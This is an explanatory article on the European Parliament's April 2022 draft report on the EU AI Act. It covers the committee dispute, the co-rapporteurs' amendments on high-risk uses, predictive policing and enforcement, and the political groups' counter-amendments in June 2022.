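# The European Parliament's 2022 draft report on the AI Act and the amendments to it

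## How Parliament amends a bill, and who negotiated this one

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which alone may propose most EU laws, put forward the first text on 21 April 2021. Two bodies then had to agree on a single version: the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. Parliament's main work on amendments began in April 2022, when Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, published a draft report proposing 309 changes. Other members proposed about 3,000 more, and the political groups spent nearly a year reducing all these proposals to the position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023.

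Members of the European Parliament sit by political group, not by country. There were seven groups at the time: The Left, the Greens/EFA, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and, on the far right, Identity and Democracy (ID). No group had a majority, so every article needed a coalition to pass.

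### What the Commission proposed

The Commission sorted AI systems by risk, as Madiega explained in *Artificial intelligence act* (2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses a listed technique (machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, statistical approaches) and that, for objectives humans set, generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Article 5 banned four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, the live use of remote biometric identification by police in public places. Companies could sell high-risk systems that met requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, cybersecurity and more. Systems were high-risk either because they formed part of products already under EU safety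 law, such as toys, cars and medical devices, or because of their use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For most Annex III uses, the provider would check its own compliance; only biometric identification needed an outside assessor. Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation carried a lighter duty of transparency, and everything else carried no new duty. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

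### Seven months over who would lead

A committee normally takes charge of a bill and appoints one of its members as rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's changes and steers them through. In June 2021 Parliament sent the AI Act to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), a natural choice because the bill was built like product-safety law. Benifei became rapporteur. In November Madiega still listed him alone, with the word "provisional" beside the committee's name.

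Four other committees wanted a larger part in the work on the bill. The European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the minutes of IMCO's meeting on 1 December, briefly describes the dispute. The committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) asked to lead jointly. The legal affairs committee (JURI) and the industry committee (ITRE) each challenged IMCO's lead, and the culture committee (CULT) asked for a formal share of the work. IMCO's chair wrote back to defend its lead, and negotiations between the committees failed. On 8 October the chairs of Parliament's committees recommended that IMCO lead together with JURI and that LIBE get only a share in certain provisions, but Parliament chose a different arrangement.

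The decision fell to the leaders of the political groups. On the evening of 1 December they split the lead between IMCO and LIBE, as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported the next day. The committees' final report on the bill (European Parliament, 2023) dates the appointments of Benifei and Tudorache to the same day. This was slow even by Brussels standards, and a year later Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) still used the delay as its opening example.

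The minutes and news reports do not record why the group leaders chose LIBE rather than JURI, but there is a good legal argument for the choice in the proposal itself. Rule 58 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure governs joint committees. An earlier version, set out in the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedures, Rule 51* (2011), required that the matter fall inseparably within the remits of several committees and be of major importance. The Commission had based its bill on two articles of the EU treaties. One concerns the internal market, which is IMCO's field. The other concerns the protection of personal data, and the Commission invoked it for the limits on live biometric identification by the police. LIBE handles policing, migration and data protection. The split also gave Renew a rapporteur alongside the S&D's, but whether that influenced the group leaders is a guess.

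Under the joint procedure, the two rapporteurs write a single draft report, which members of both committees debate and vote on together. Benifei and Tudorache therefore had to agree with each other before they could propose anything to the political groups.

### The five opinion committees

Five more committees gave opinions, each with its own rapporteur: Eva Maydell (EPP) for industry, Axel Voss (EPP) for legal affairs, Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) for culture, Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) for the environment and Josianne Cutajar (S&D) for transport.

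The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 12 September, only calls on the lead committees "to take into account" its amendments. The transport and environment committees could ask for little more than this, but the industry, legal affairs and culture committees had more power because they were associated committees under Rule 57. Under an earlier version of that rule, published by the European Parliament (2013), the lead committee must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote where they concern matters in the associated committee's exclusive competence. Where competence is shared, the lead committee may reject the amendments, but the associated committee can then put them directly to the full Parliament.

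JURI lost the lead but was still given some of the most important articles in the bill. According to *KI-VO* (2023), an overview of the committees by the law firm Taylor Wessing, JURI had exclusive competence over the information that providers must give users (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes (Article 52) and voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69). ITRE was responsible for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and the measures for small firms and start-ups (Article 55). CULT had a part in deciding which systems count as high-risk.

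### From draft report to negotiating position

Before Benifei and Tudorache presented a text, the joint committee held two public sessions. On 25 January 2022, members questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022) of that meeting. On 21 March, they heard six outside experts. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022) lists among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Lukas Klingholz of the German digital industry association Bitkom and Sarah Chander of the digital rights network EDRi.

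The draft report followed on 20 April. Such reports show the Commission's wording in the left column and the rapporteurs' proposed wording in the right. They are not binding and serve as a starting point for negotiation. The committees discussed the draft on 11 May, and members then tabled their own amendments in the same format, ranging from single-word changes to the deletion of whole articles.

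By the end of June the tabled amendments filled nine documents. The joint committee met to consider them on 30 June, and according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), the meeting ran from 14.03 to 15.02, a little over one second per amendment. The main bargaining took place in closed meetings between the co-rapporteurs and the shadow rapporteurs, the members each political group appoints to follow a bill and negotiate on it. They went through the Act in portions and wrote compromise amendments, common texts meant to replace the individual ones. By October they had reached an eighth batch. On 26 October the joint committee held a 46-minute public debate on the compromises so far.

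Once the shadow rapporteurs have settled what they can, the two committees vote together on the compromises and any remaining disputes. They did so on 11 May 2023. The full Parliament voted on the result on 14 June, and the text it adopted was its negotiating position, not yet law. Talks with the Council, in which the Commission also takes part, began the same month. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an online tracker of the bill, the talks ended in a provisional deal on 9 December 2023.

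### How a compromise amendment works

A committee cannot sensibly vote on 3,000 amendments one at a time, especially when many rewrite the same sentence in different ways, so the negotiators draft compromise amendments. A compromise amendment is a new version of an article that uses pieces of the amendments to it and lists those amendments by number. If the committees adopt the compromise, the listed amendments fall, meaning they lapse without a separate vote. If the committees reject it, the individual amendments can still be put to a vote.

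A different joint committee worked on a bill about transfers of money and crypto-assets. On its voting list, *ECON-LIBE Voting Session* (2022), a single vote for "COMP A" settled 31 amendments.

*AI Act* (2022), a working draft dated 21 October 2022, still contains the negotiators' notes. Its first item concerns Article 70, which requires the authorities that inspect AI systems to keep what they learn confidential. The negotiators listed 17 amendments under "Cover": six from the co-rapporteurs, five from EPP members, three from Renew, two from the S&D and one from the ECR. Bracketed numbers in the text show where the wording came from. One new clause, which limits authorities to requesting only the data they strictly need, draws on one amendment each from the EPP, Renew and the ECR. Another sentence lets the Commission and the member states share confidential information with regulators outside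 the EU. The word "strictly" before "necessary" in that sentence comes from the co-rapporteurs, and a condition about respecting trade agreements comes from the EPP.

Five amendments went under "Fall" because the negotiators took nothing from them. They would lapse along with the rest. One of the five came from JURI's opinion, and the lead committees were free to drop it because JURI did not have exclusive competence over the article on confidentiality.

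The remaining two, from the S&D and the Greens, were "Parked". The negotiators parked an amendment to keep it under consideration when it depended on a dispute they had not yet settled. Later in the same draft, they parked a Greens amendment about AI in employment, and an EPP one because it depended on the debate over Article 7, which lets the Commission extend the list of high-risk uses.

The draft is a first version and contains small errors, such as two S&D amendments on fines that are listed under both "Cover" and "Fall", but it gives a fair idea of which groups were part of the bargain. The compromise on Article 71, on penalties, listed 26 amendments under "Fall", including at least one from each of the seven groups. Most groups got something back elsewhere, but ID did not. Its members had eight amendments across five compromises in the batch, and all eight were listed under "Fall".

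### The shadow rapporteurs

Because two committees led on the bill, most groups had two shadow rapporteurs, one in each. The S&D and Renew each needed only one, because a co-rapporteur already represented the group in the other committee. Madiega (2024), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a later edition of the same briefing, names twelve shadow rapporteurs but does not give their committees. The minutes of the joint meetings show the committee for most of them.

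| Group | IMCO | LIBE |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | Deirdre Clune | Axel Voss |
| S&D | (Benifei, co-rapporteur) | Petar Vitanov |
| Renew | Svenja Hahn | (Tudorache, co-rapporteur) |
| Greens/EFA | Kim van Sparrentak | Sergey Lagodinsky |
| ECR | Kosma Złotowski | Rob Rooken |
| ID | Jean-Lin Lacapelle (probably) | Jaak Madison (probably) |
| The Left | Kateřina Konečná | Cornelia Ernst |

We can infer that Rooken held the ECR's other seat, since Złotowski had the one in IMCO. ID's two negotiators are less certain. Lacapelle spoke at the first joint meeting in January 2022, but nobody from ID spoke in the June or October debates, which is consistent with what happened to the group's amendments.

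At the meeting of 30 June 2022, Tom Vandenkendelaere spoke for the EPP on the IMCO side, almost certainly as a stand-in for Clune. She was already the EPP's shadow in November 2021, when IMCO still led alone. She spoke at the joint meetings of January and March 2022, was absent in June, and was back in the EPP's IMCO slot on 26 October, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022) of that day. Madiega still listed her in March 2024. An IMCO rule at the time also allowed each group one speaker on a bill, normally the shadow "or stand-in".

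Similarly, on the LIBE side, Lena Düpont spoke for the EPP in Voss's absence in March, and Emil Radev did so in October. Voss was also JURI's rapporteur, responsible for that committee's opinion while he negotiated for his group in LIBE. On 30 June he spoke twice, once for each committee.

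## What the two co-rapporteurs agreed in April 2022

The draft report (European Parliament, 2022), dated 20 April, runs to 161 pages, nearly all of them amendments. Benifei and Tudorache gave their reasons in the explanatory statement, which takes up the last three pages. They wrote there that the draft "contains the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree", so a subject may be missing even though one or both of them cared about it.

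Some readers took the draft for Parliament's position. A notice on the German legal site CR-online, presented as a European Parliament (2022) press release, announced that Parliament had adopted its position on 20 April. The mistake probably comes from the draft's opening pages. A draft report begins with the resolution that Parliament would pass if it accepted the amendments, worded as though the vote had already happened. In this one, Parliament "adopts its position", asks the Commission to come back to it if the proposal changes substantially, and instructs its President to forward the result. The notice repeats all three statements as news. The same page of the draft has a row of zeros in place of the number of the committees' report, which had not yet been assigned.

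Better-informed readers were also imprecise about the draft's status. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) called it the committees' "negotiating position", though neither committee had voted on it. According to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, the plan that April was to hold the final vote on 9 November. Parliament reached its position seven months after that date.

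### What they left open

The largest omission is remote biometric identification. The co-rapporteurs left the Commission's limited ban on live use by the police unchanged and only reworked some related definitions. Amendment 64 creates a category of "biometrics-based data", such as facial expressions, pulse or gait, which need not identify anyone. Amendments 67 and 68 use this category to widen the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

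Both men were aware of the issue of biometric recognition in public spaces. When the committees debated the draft on 11 May, several members of Benifei's group announced amendments to ban the practice, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. In an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS later that year, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, Tudorache said he expected a long and very difficult conversation about the subject.

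The draft report set no separate duties for general-purpose AI but did not exempt it. On 11 May Tudorache rejected the Council's arguments for excluding certain types of AI from the law, and then assured vendors of general-purpose systems that they would not bear a regulatory burden. The two statements are compatible because Article 28 determines who counts as the provider. Under amendments 132 and 134, a company takes on the provider's duties if it makes an AI system high-risk by giving it a new purpose or substantially modifying it. Amendment 135 releases the original provider from those duties. Tudorache told CSIS that code with no purpose yet poses none of the listed risks, so liability should move to whoever gives it a purpose. However, the second company may know little about how the original provider built and trained the system, and the draft does not oblige the original provider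 to help.

The co-rapporteurs also left Article 43 unchanged, so most providers of high-risk systems would still check their own compliance. Tudorache favoured this, while other members wanted outside assessors. IAPP also listed regulatory sandboxes among the unresolved issues. These are supervised settings in which companies test a system with the regulator before selling it. The draft contains six amendments on sandboxes (173–178), but they are modest. Tudorache wanted sandboxes at national, regional and municipal level.

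### Definition, high-risk list and data

Amendment 55 widens the definition of AI with two edits. The co-rapporteurs deleted "human-defined" from "human-defined objectives", which rules out the argument that a system falls outside the law because no person set its goals. They also added "hypotheses" to the possible outputs. They kept the list of techniques. Tudorache told the committees that a narrow definition would leave gaps in which companies could use AI without oversight.

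The change to Article 7 matters more. The Commission could already add new uses to Annex III, but only within its eight areas. Amendments 78 to 80 would have let it add whole areas, provided the risk was at least as great as that of the systems already listed. It would have had to consult affected groups, industry and civil society first, and publish its assessment. The 2024 law again limited the Commission to adding uses within fixed areas.

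The co-rapporteurs also rewrote the list itself:

| Amendment | Change to Annex III |
|---|---|
| 287 | Adds security components of critical infrastructure, and the supply of internet |
| 288 | Adds systems that set learning objectives or allocate personalised tasks to students |
| 289 | Adds systems for children that significantly affect their personal development |
| 290 | Ends the exemption for small providers that score credit for their own use |
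| 291 | Adds decisions on eligibility for health and life insurance |
| 292 | Adds the sorting of emergency calls, police dispatch and the triage of emergency patients |
| 293–294 | Removes predictive policing, which moves to the list of bans |
| 295–296 | Adds systems that influence voters or count ballots |
| 297 | Adds text that falsely appears to be human-written, and deepfakes of real people |

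Amendment 297 is unusual because most high-risk uses involve a decision about somebody, such as whether to grant a loan or a school place, while here the co-rapporteurs were worried about deception. Their examples of text by "AI authors" include novels and scripts as well as news and scientific articles. A program that wrote passable novels would have needed the same risk management and documentation as one that screened job applicants. Under amendment 146, professional users would also have had to disclose that a machine wrote the text every time someone was exposed to it. The co-rapporteurs proposed this seven months before ChatGPT was released. They insisted that a high-risk label did not imply disapproval and that compliance would help a product succeed.

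The co-rapporteurs agreed to relax the data requirements, as industry had asked. The Commission's proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard hardly any large dataset meets. Amendment 96 requires this only "to the best extent possible", taking into account the state of the art. Where only the user holds the data, amendment 99 allows a contract to make the user responsible for it.

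Amendment 98 is harder to defend. It deleted the Commission's proposal to let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The co-rapporteurs argued that the Act should not create a separate legal basis for processing personal data. Yet their own amendment 95 requires providers to detect and mitigate bias, and it is difficult to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. The 2024 law restored the permission, with safeguards. In March 2026, MEPs revising the law provisionally agreed on "clearer conditions" for such processing, according to IAPP's *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus*.

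### Users, registration and complaints

The Commission had placed most duties on providers. The co-rapporteurs moved some towards users, the organisations that deploy a system. Users would have to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them (amendment 145) and assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems (137 and 138, which are nearly identical). Both users and providers would have to report serious incidents to the authorities, within 72 hours instead of 15 days (227–228).

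Public bodies would have to register their use of high-risk systems in a public EU database (172). Amendment 309 lists what they must enter, including a summary of "the fundamental rights impact assessment". It refers to this assessment as an obligation under the Act, but no amendment creates that obligation. Most likely, the co-rapporteurs discussed one, failed to agree on it in time and forgot to delete the reference. Benifei said on 11 May that he would ask for an impact assessment, and a European Parliament summary shows that Parliament's 2023 position included one.

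The Commission proposal gave the people affected by AI no way to complain. Amendment 269 lets them complain to a national authority if they believe a system has breached their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must give a preliminary response within three months and a decision within six. Under amendment 270, they can go to court against the decision, or against an authority that fails to act. The recital in amendment 46 also mentions compensation for damage, but no article provides for it, and a recital can only help to interpret a law.

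### When the Commission could step in

Under the Commission's proposal, national authorities would enforce the Act, and the Commission would mainly settle disputes when one country objected to another's measures. Tudorache thought this was a mistake. He told CSIS that 27 regulators would interpret the same rules in 27 ways, as companies had found with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. He also said that most governments would struggle to hire enough experts.

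Amendments 258 to 267 therefore give the Commission powers of its own, modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the new Article 68a it could open a case, on its own initiative or on the recommendation of a board of national regulators, if any of these conditions held:

- It or the board had sufficient reason to believe that a system's breach of the Act amounted to a "widespread infringement".
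- It or the board had sufficient reason to believe that a system posed a risk to at least 45 million citizens, about a tenth of the EU's population.
- A system was suspected of breaching the Act in two or more member states, and the national authorities there had taken no action.

The explanatory statement gives three member states for the last condition, but Article 68a and the recital (amendment 40) give two. Two is correct, since the article would have been the binding text. If an unlawful hiring system were in use only in Belgium and the Netherlands, and both authorities ignored it, the Commission could take the case under Article 68a but not under the condition in the explanatory statement.

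Amendment 74 takes the term "widespread infringement" from consumer law and uses it for breaches that involve, roughly, three or more member states. Either the breach harms people in at least two member states besides the one where it began or where the company is based, or the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at the same time. Amendment 75 adds a larger category for breaches that cover two-thirds of the member states and two-thirds of the EU's population.

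Once the Commission opened a case, the national authority would have to stop its own investigation and hand over the file. The Commission could demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, reverse engineer a system and request its source code. It would then send the company its preliminary findings and, if it still found a breach, order the company to comply by a deadline. If the company failed to comply, the Commission could restrict or ban the system. It could also impose fines, including up to 2% of annual turnover for obstructing an investigation.

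The chapter seems to have been written in haste, since several cross-references point to the wrong article and one points to an Article 67e that does not exist. It is also less than Tudorache wanted, since he told CSIS that he had proposed a European AI centre in his own amendments. The 2024 law left most enforcement with national authorities and gave the Commission, through its AI Office, supervision of general-purpose models. Parliament's and the Council's positions on the 2026 revision both strengthen that office, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

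### Predictive policing, from high-risk use to partial ban

The Commission had listed predictive policing in two entries of Annex III. One covered police systems that assess the risk of a person offending, reoffending or becoming a victim of crime. The other covered police systems that predict offences by profiling people or by assessing their personality traits or past criminal behaviour. Police could use either kind if it met the requirements for high-risk systems.

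Amendment 76 merges most of this wording into a new ban in Article 5, and amendments 293 and 294 delete the old entries. The co-rapporteurs argued that such systems violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence because they place a person under suspicion for resembling people who committed crimes. The ban does not mention the police, so it would also have covered a private company that scored people's likelihood of offending, although the recital in amendment 16 refers only to law enforcement.

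The ban does not cover systems that assess who might become a victim of crime, but amendment 293 deletes them from Annex III with the rest of their entry. Software that estimated, for example, which women were at risk from a violent partner would therefore have lost its high-risk status without being banned. This looks like an oversight, and the 2024 law lists such systems as high-risk again.

A larger gap concerned software that some police forces use to predict where burglaries will happen, without naming anyone. In a joint statement, Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), European NGOs argued that the ban would probably not cover this software. They objected that it learns from past policing, so it sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already watch most closely.

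Parliament's 2023 text partly accommodated them. SCL's *MEP committees adopt draft negotiating mandate for AI Act* (2023) reports that the committees voted in May for a ban covering predictions based on location as well as profiling and past criminal behaviour. The legal wording was narrower than this suggests. It listed "the person's location" as a characteristic of an individual, so it was arguable whether the ban covered a map of likely burglaries that was not tied to any individual. The text also covered administrative offences.

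The 2024 law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, kept a ban but narrowed it considerably. It forbids systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It dropped the references to location and administrative offences. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Systems that police use to assess the risk of offending based on more than profiling alone are classed as high-risk, as the Commission had first proposed.

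Amendment 76 would have banned software that scores prisoners for parole by combining their past convictions with a personal profile. Under the 2024 law, this software is probably lawful, subject to the high-risk requirements, because the law's ban covers only scores based "solely" on a profile, and convictions are facts about what a person has done. The co-rapporteurs won this ban, which the Commission had not proposed, and it has applied since February 2025. But it still allows much of what they had meant to forbid, since a police force can usually add some other fact to a profile.

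### Reactions in the spring of 2022

Civil society groups liked the draft's remedies but thought its list of bans was too short. In its press release *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act*, the digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the "partial ban" on predictive policing but complained that the exceptions for live biometric identification were so broad that they practically gave the technology a legal basis. On 21 April, EDRi called for "red lines" on emotion recognition, place-based predictive policing and other practices, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EDRi calls on MEPs to strengthen measures* (2022).

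The joint statement followed on 4 May. The NGOs wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in public places, live or from recordings, by public or private bodies. They asked for bans on AI lie detectors and risk profiling in migration, and for a right to an explanation of individual decisions. They also wanted the Commission to be able to extend the list of bans, as it could extend Annex III, because a closed list would go out of date.

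The co-rapporteurs did not explain why they left the list of bans closed. One credible legal justification is that the EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a law, and banning an entire practice is hard to describe as non-essential. The NGOs could fairly reply that the same is true of adding a new high-risk area.

Fair Trials and its partners praised the draft's broad definition of AI and its lack of loopholes for general-purpose systems. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group, wrote in *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations* that it was relieved the draft had not followed Axel Voss, the EPP negotiator, in excluding national security from the Act. The group also regretted that private companies would not have to register their use of high-risk systems, and that the draft ignored the environmental impact of AI.

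Industry worried about the regulatory burden. The German industry federation BDI published its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act* on 8 July 2022. It welcomed many of the amendments but called for "significant changes" and for unbureaucratic, innovation-friendly rules. The co-rapporteurs had already tried to answer this worry. Their statement argued that clearer rules would help businesses, and Tudorache estimated to CSIS that 80 to 90% of AI would not be regulated at all.

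The EPP was not convinced. In the debate of 11 May, Voss warned against hindering AI development and wanted the law to focus more on autonomous systems. Deirdre Clune, his colleague in IMCO, said that industry and academics found some of the definitions hard to interpret, and asked for a review.

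## What the political groups asked for in June 2022

Other members had until 1 June, an extended deadline, to propose their own changes. Their amendments are in nine documents dated 13 June, and are numbered from 310 because the draft report had used the first 309 numbers. Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's records, lists amendments by member. The highest number in its *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* is 3311, so members tabled at least 3,002 amendments. Few if any can have followed number 3311, because it concerns Annex IX, the last part of the Act.

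Table.Media reported more than 3,300 amendments on 21 June, but ten days later its article *AI Act* gave a total of over 3,000. The larger figure most likely includes the draft report's 309 amendments, since adding them to the other 3,002 makes 3,311.

Many of the 3,000 amendments were duplicates. The first two, 310 from Voss and 311 from members of Renew, add the same line mentioning the European Central Bank's opinion. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists ten amendments to recitals 18 to 22 that make only five changes, each twice, presumably because Tudorache signed the same text with two sets of colleagues. Members also split single demands across several amendments. Voss used thirteen to delete the thirteen points of Article 17, which set out what a provider's quality management system must contain.

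Members therefore made far fewer than 3,000 separate demands, but comparing the texts would not give the true number, because identical amendments can have opposite purposes. Recital 19 says that police should not use live biometric identification in public except in three situations. Tudorache (amendment 464) and Tomas Tobé of the EPP (amendment 462) both proposed deleting the recital, but Tudorache wanted a ban without exceptions, while Tobé wanted no ban.

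Totals for individual members also need care, because each committee numbers its amendments separately and Parltrack adds them together. The legal affairs committee, for example, had its own amendment 310, signed by four Social Democrats, Ibán García Del Blanco, Tiemo Wölken, René Repasi and Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (European Parliament, *Amendments 310*, 2022). Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 363 amendments for Hahn, almost the same as Tudorache's 361, but hers include some from the legal affairs committee. Voss's 491 all seem to come from the joint committee, which would mean he signed about one in six of the total.

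### The EPP

Voss made the EPP's case at greatest length. He wrote in amendment 612 that AI systems "do not operate in a lawless world" because data protection, product liability and anti-discrimination law already apply to them. He wanted the Commission to weigh a system's benefits, and the disadvantages of not using it, before adding it to the high-risk list (amendments 1533 and 1534). Companies would have four years to prepare for the law instead of two (amendment 3002).

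The EPP wanted a definition of AI based on that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in CEPA's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Debate Heats Up* that the EPP hoped a shared definition would help democracies, including the United States, agree on trustworthy AI. Voss proposed such a definition in amendment 906. He also proposed deleting logic-based and statistical methods from the Act's list of techniques (amendments 3015 and 3020), which would leave only machine learning.

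He was trying to keep older software out of the law. Banks have long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and amendment 357 distinguishes it from AI by name. But his definition also covers systems whose models people build "manually", which fairly describes an old-fashioned rule-based program, so a company selling one could not have been sure it was exempt.

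Voss's changes to the high-risk category went further. The Commission treated every system listed in Annex III as high-risk. Under amendments 1436 and 1445, a listed system would be high-risk only if it made a final decision that put someone's health, safety or fundamental rights significantly at risk, and the provider would judge this for itself. Amendment 1569 could exempt a high-risk system from some or all of the requirements if countermeasures or built-in safeguards dealt sufficiently with the risk.

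Two of Voss's amendments differ on software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, who then chooses whom to interview. The Commission's proposal classed this software as high-risk. Amendment 1436 would change that because the recruiter makes the final decision, but amendment 3105 keeps recruitment software on the high-risk list if it materially influences a decision.

There is a good argument for some filter, since a list of uses will catch trivial tools along with dangerous ones. But "final decision" is a poor test. In its own article on human oversight, the Commission warned that people tend to rely automatically on a machine's output, and a recruiter with 500 applications may read only those ranked highest.

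Several other amendments would have taken whole categories out of the high-risk rules:

- Credit scoring would leave Annex III (3126).
- Systems that businesses use among themselves would be exempt if they did not directly affect people (875).
- Medical devices would move to a part of Annex II where only a review clause of the Act applied (843, 3033, 3039), which would leave them to the existing law on medical devices.

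Voss accepted some duties. He kept predictive policing as a high-risk use (3153, 3179), whereas the joint draft banned most of it. The joint draft had also deleted the permission to process sensitive data to correct bias, but he strengthened it (1738). He would have made users who ignored a provider's instructions solely responsible for the consequences (2037).

Voss asked for more regulation of general-purpose AI than the co-rapporteurs, whose joint draft, as Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* points out, had no amendments on the subject. He defined it in amendment 925 as AI that can perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, in many contexts. He also proposed a new Article 23a (amendment 1976), under which a company that adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose would become its provider. The original developer would still have to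 meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, information for users, accuracy and cybersecurity if the system might be used for a high-risk purpose. The developer would also have to guard against foreseeable misuse and give the new provider the information it needed to comply.

Voss's article improved on the joint draft, which had not required the original developer to help the second company. But Voss qualified the developer's duties with "to the extent appropriate and feasible", and under the article's last paragraph, suppliers of general-purpose programming interfaces were not providers. Developers often sell access to large models through such interfaces, so a developer could have argued that the paragraph exempted it from all the duties in the article.

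Voss accepted the Commission's ban on live biometric identification by police but widened the exceptions. Police could use it against threats to health and critical infrastructure as well as to life, and the threat would no longer have to be imminent (1266). They could also use it to find suspects in a wider range of crimes, if national law set a maximum sentence of at least five years (1280).

Two Swedish members of his group wanted to drop the ban altogether. Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* and Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Arba KOKALARI related to 2021/0106(COD)* contain the same amendments, so the two evidently signed them together. They asked for a "permissive legislative framework" that would not divert companies' money from research to compliance (329). They and Voss differed on most of the main questions:

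| Question | Voss | Tobé and Kokalari |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques that count as AI | Machine learning only (3015, 3020) | Machine learning and logic-based methods (3021) |
| Live biometric identification by police | Banned, with wider exceptions (1266, 1280) | Allowed as a high-risk use (1230, 3155) |
| Changes to the high-risk list | The Commission may add and remove uses (1467, 1548) | Only a new law can change it (1459, 2967) |
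| Recruitment software | High-risk if it makes or materially influences decisions (3105) | High-risk only if it makes the final decision (3107) |
| General-purpose AI | Duties for the original developer (1976) | No amendment |

Tobé and Kokalari's new entry in Annex III would have added little, because the Commission had already listed biometric identification there. Their important change was to delete the ban. They also proposed deleting the paragraph that required a judge or an independent authority to approve each use (1365), but kept a non-binding recital saying that police should need such approval (489).

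They had a stronger case for wanting Parliament and the Council to decide themselves whether to add uses to the high-risk list, because an addition can impose heavy costs on an industry. But this would have made additions slower, since the AI Act itself took more than three years to pass. They also proposed abolishing the public database of high-risk systems (2606) and cutting the maximum fine for most breaches from €20 million or 4% of turnover to €1 million or 1% (2852).

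### The Social Democrats and Renew

The joint draft contained only what Benifei and Tudorache could easily agree on, so they also tabled amendments as ordinary members. Tudorache signed 361, and Parltrack's *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 254. Even if Benifei's total includes a few from other committees, they signed roughly twice as many amendments separately as they had together.

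The Social Democrats disagreed among themselves about how to state the law's purpose. In the Commission's first recital, the purpose is to improve the functioning of the internal market. Birgit Sippel, a German member, rewrote the recital in amendment 314 to begin with protecting fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment from the harmful effects of AI, and to mention innovation and the market afterwards (Parltrack, *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Benifei's amendment to the same recital, 316, still begins with the market.

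The order mattered a little because Sippel's version gave judges a reason to favour the person affected over the company where an article was unclear. Benifei's version fitted better with the treaty article on the internal market, which is the legal basis for most of the Act.

Bertuzzi reported that members on the left wanted a broad, general definition of AI instead of a list of techniques, so that the law would not go out of date. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, based his definition on the ability to perceive, reason and act (amendment 359, in Parltrack's *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*). Voss's wording is similar and also starts with a system that perceives its environment. The two sides were closer on the sentence defining AI than on which older techniques the definition should cover.

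The Social Democrats also wanted higher fines, set without regard to a company's size and market share. Renew and the EPP wanted lower fines. Voss wanted authorities to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent and how far the company had cooperated (2869, 2870).

The Social Democrats, Renew and the Greens called for a complete ban on biometric identification, without the Commission's exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks or finding missing people. Bertuzzi thought a majority of Parliament was likely to support the ban.

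Tudorache made the case for the ban largely in the Commission's own words. Recital 18 already said that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from exercising their freedom of assembly. In amendments 450 and 451, he kept this reasoning and added one sentence saying that the use of these systems in public places "should therefore be prohibited". The Commission had used the same reasoning to support a ban with exceptions, because it thought that finding a missing child or stopping an attack could outweigh the harm. Supporters of a full ban could answer that a city needs the cameras and software in place before any emergency, so the exceptions would lead to the surveillance that the rule was meant to prevent.

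Tudorache wanted to go further than the Commission on other practices too. Amendment 443 says police should not use AI to predict who will offend. Amendment 434 extends the reasoning against social scoring to undeserved privileges, so that a city could not reward residents for high scores, in addition to being barred from punishing them for low ones.

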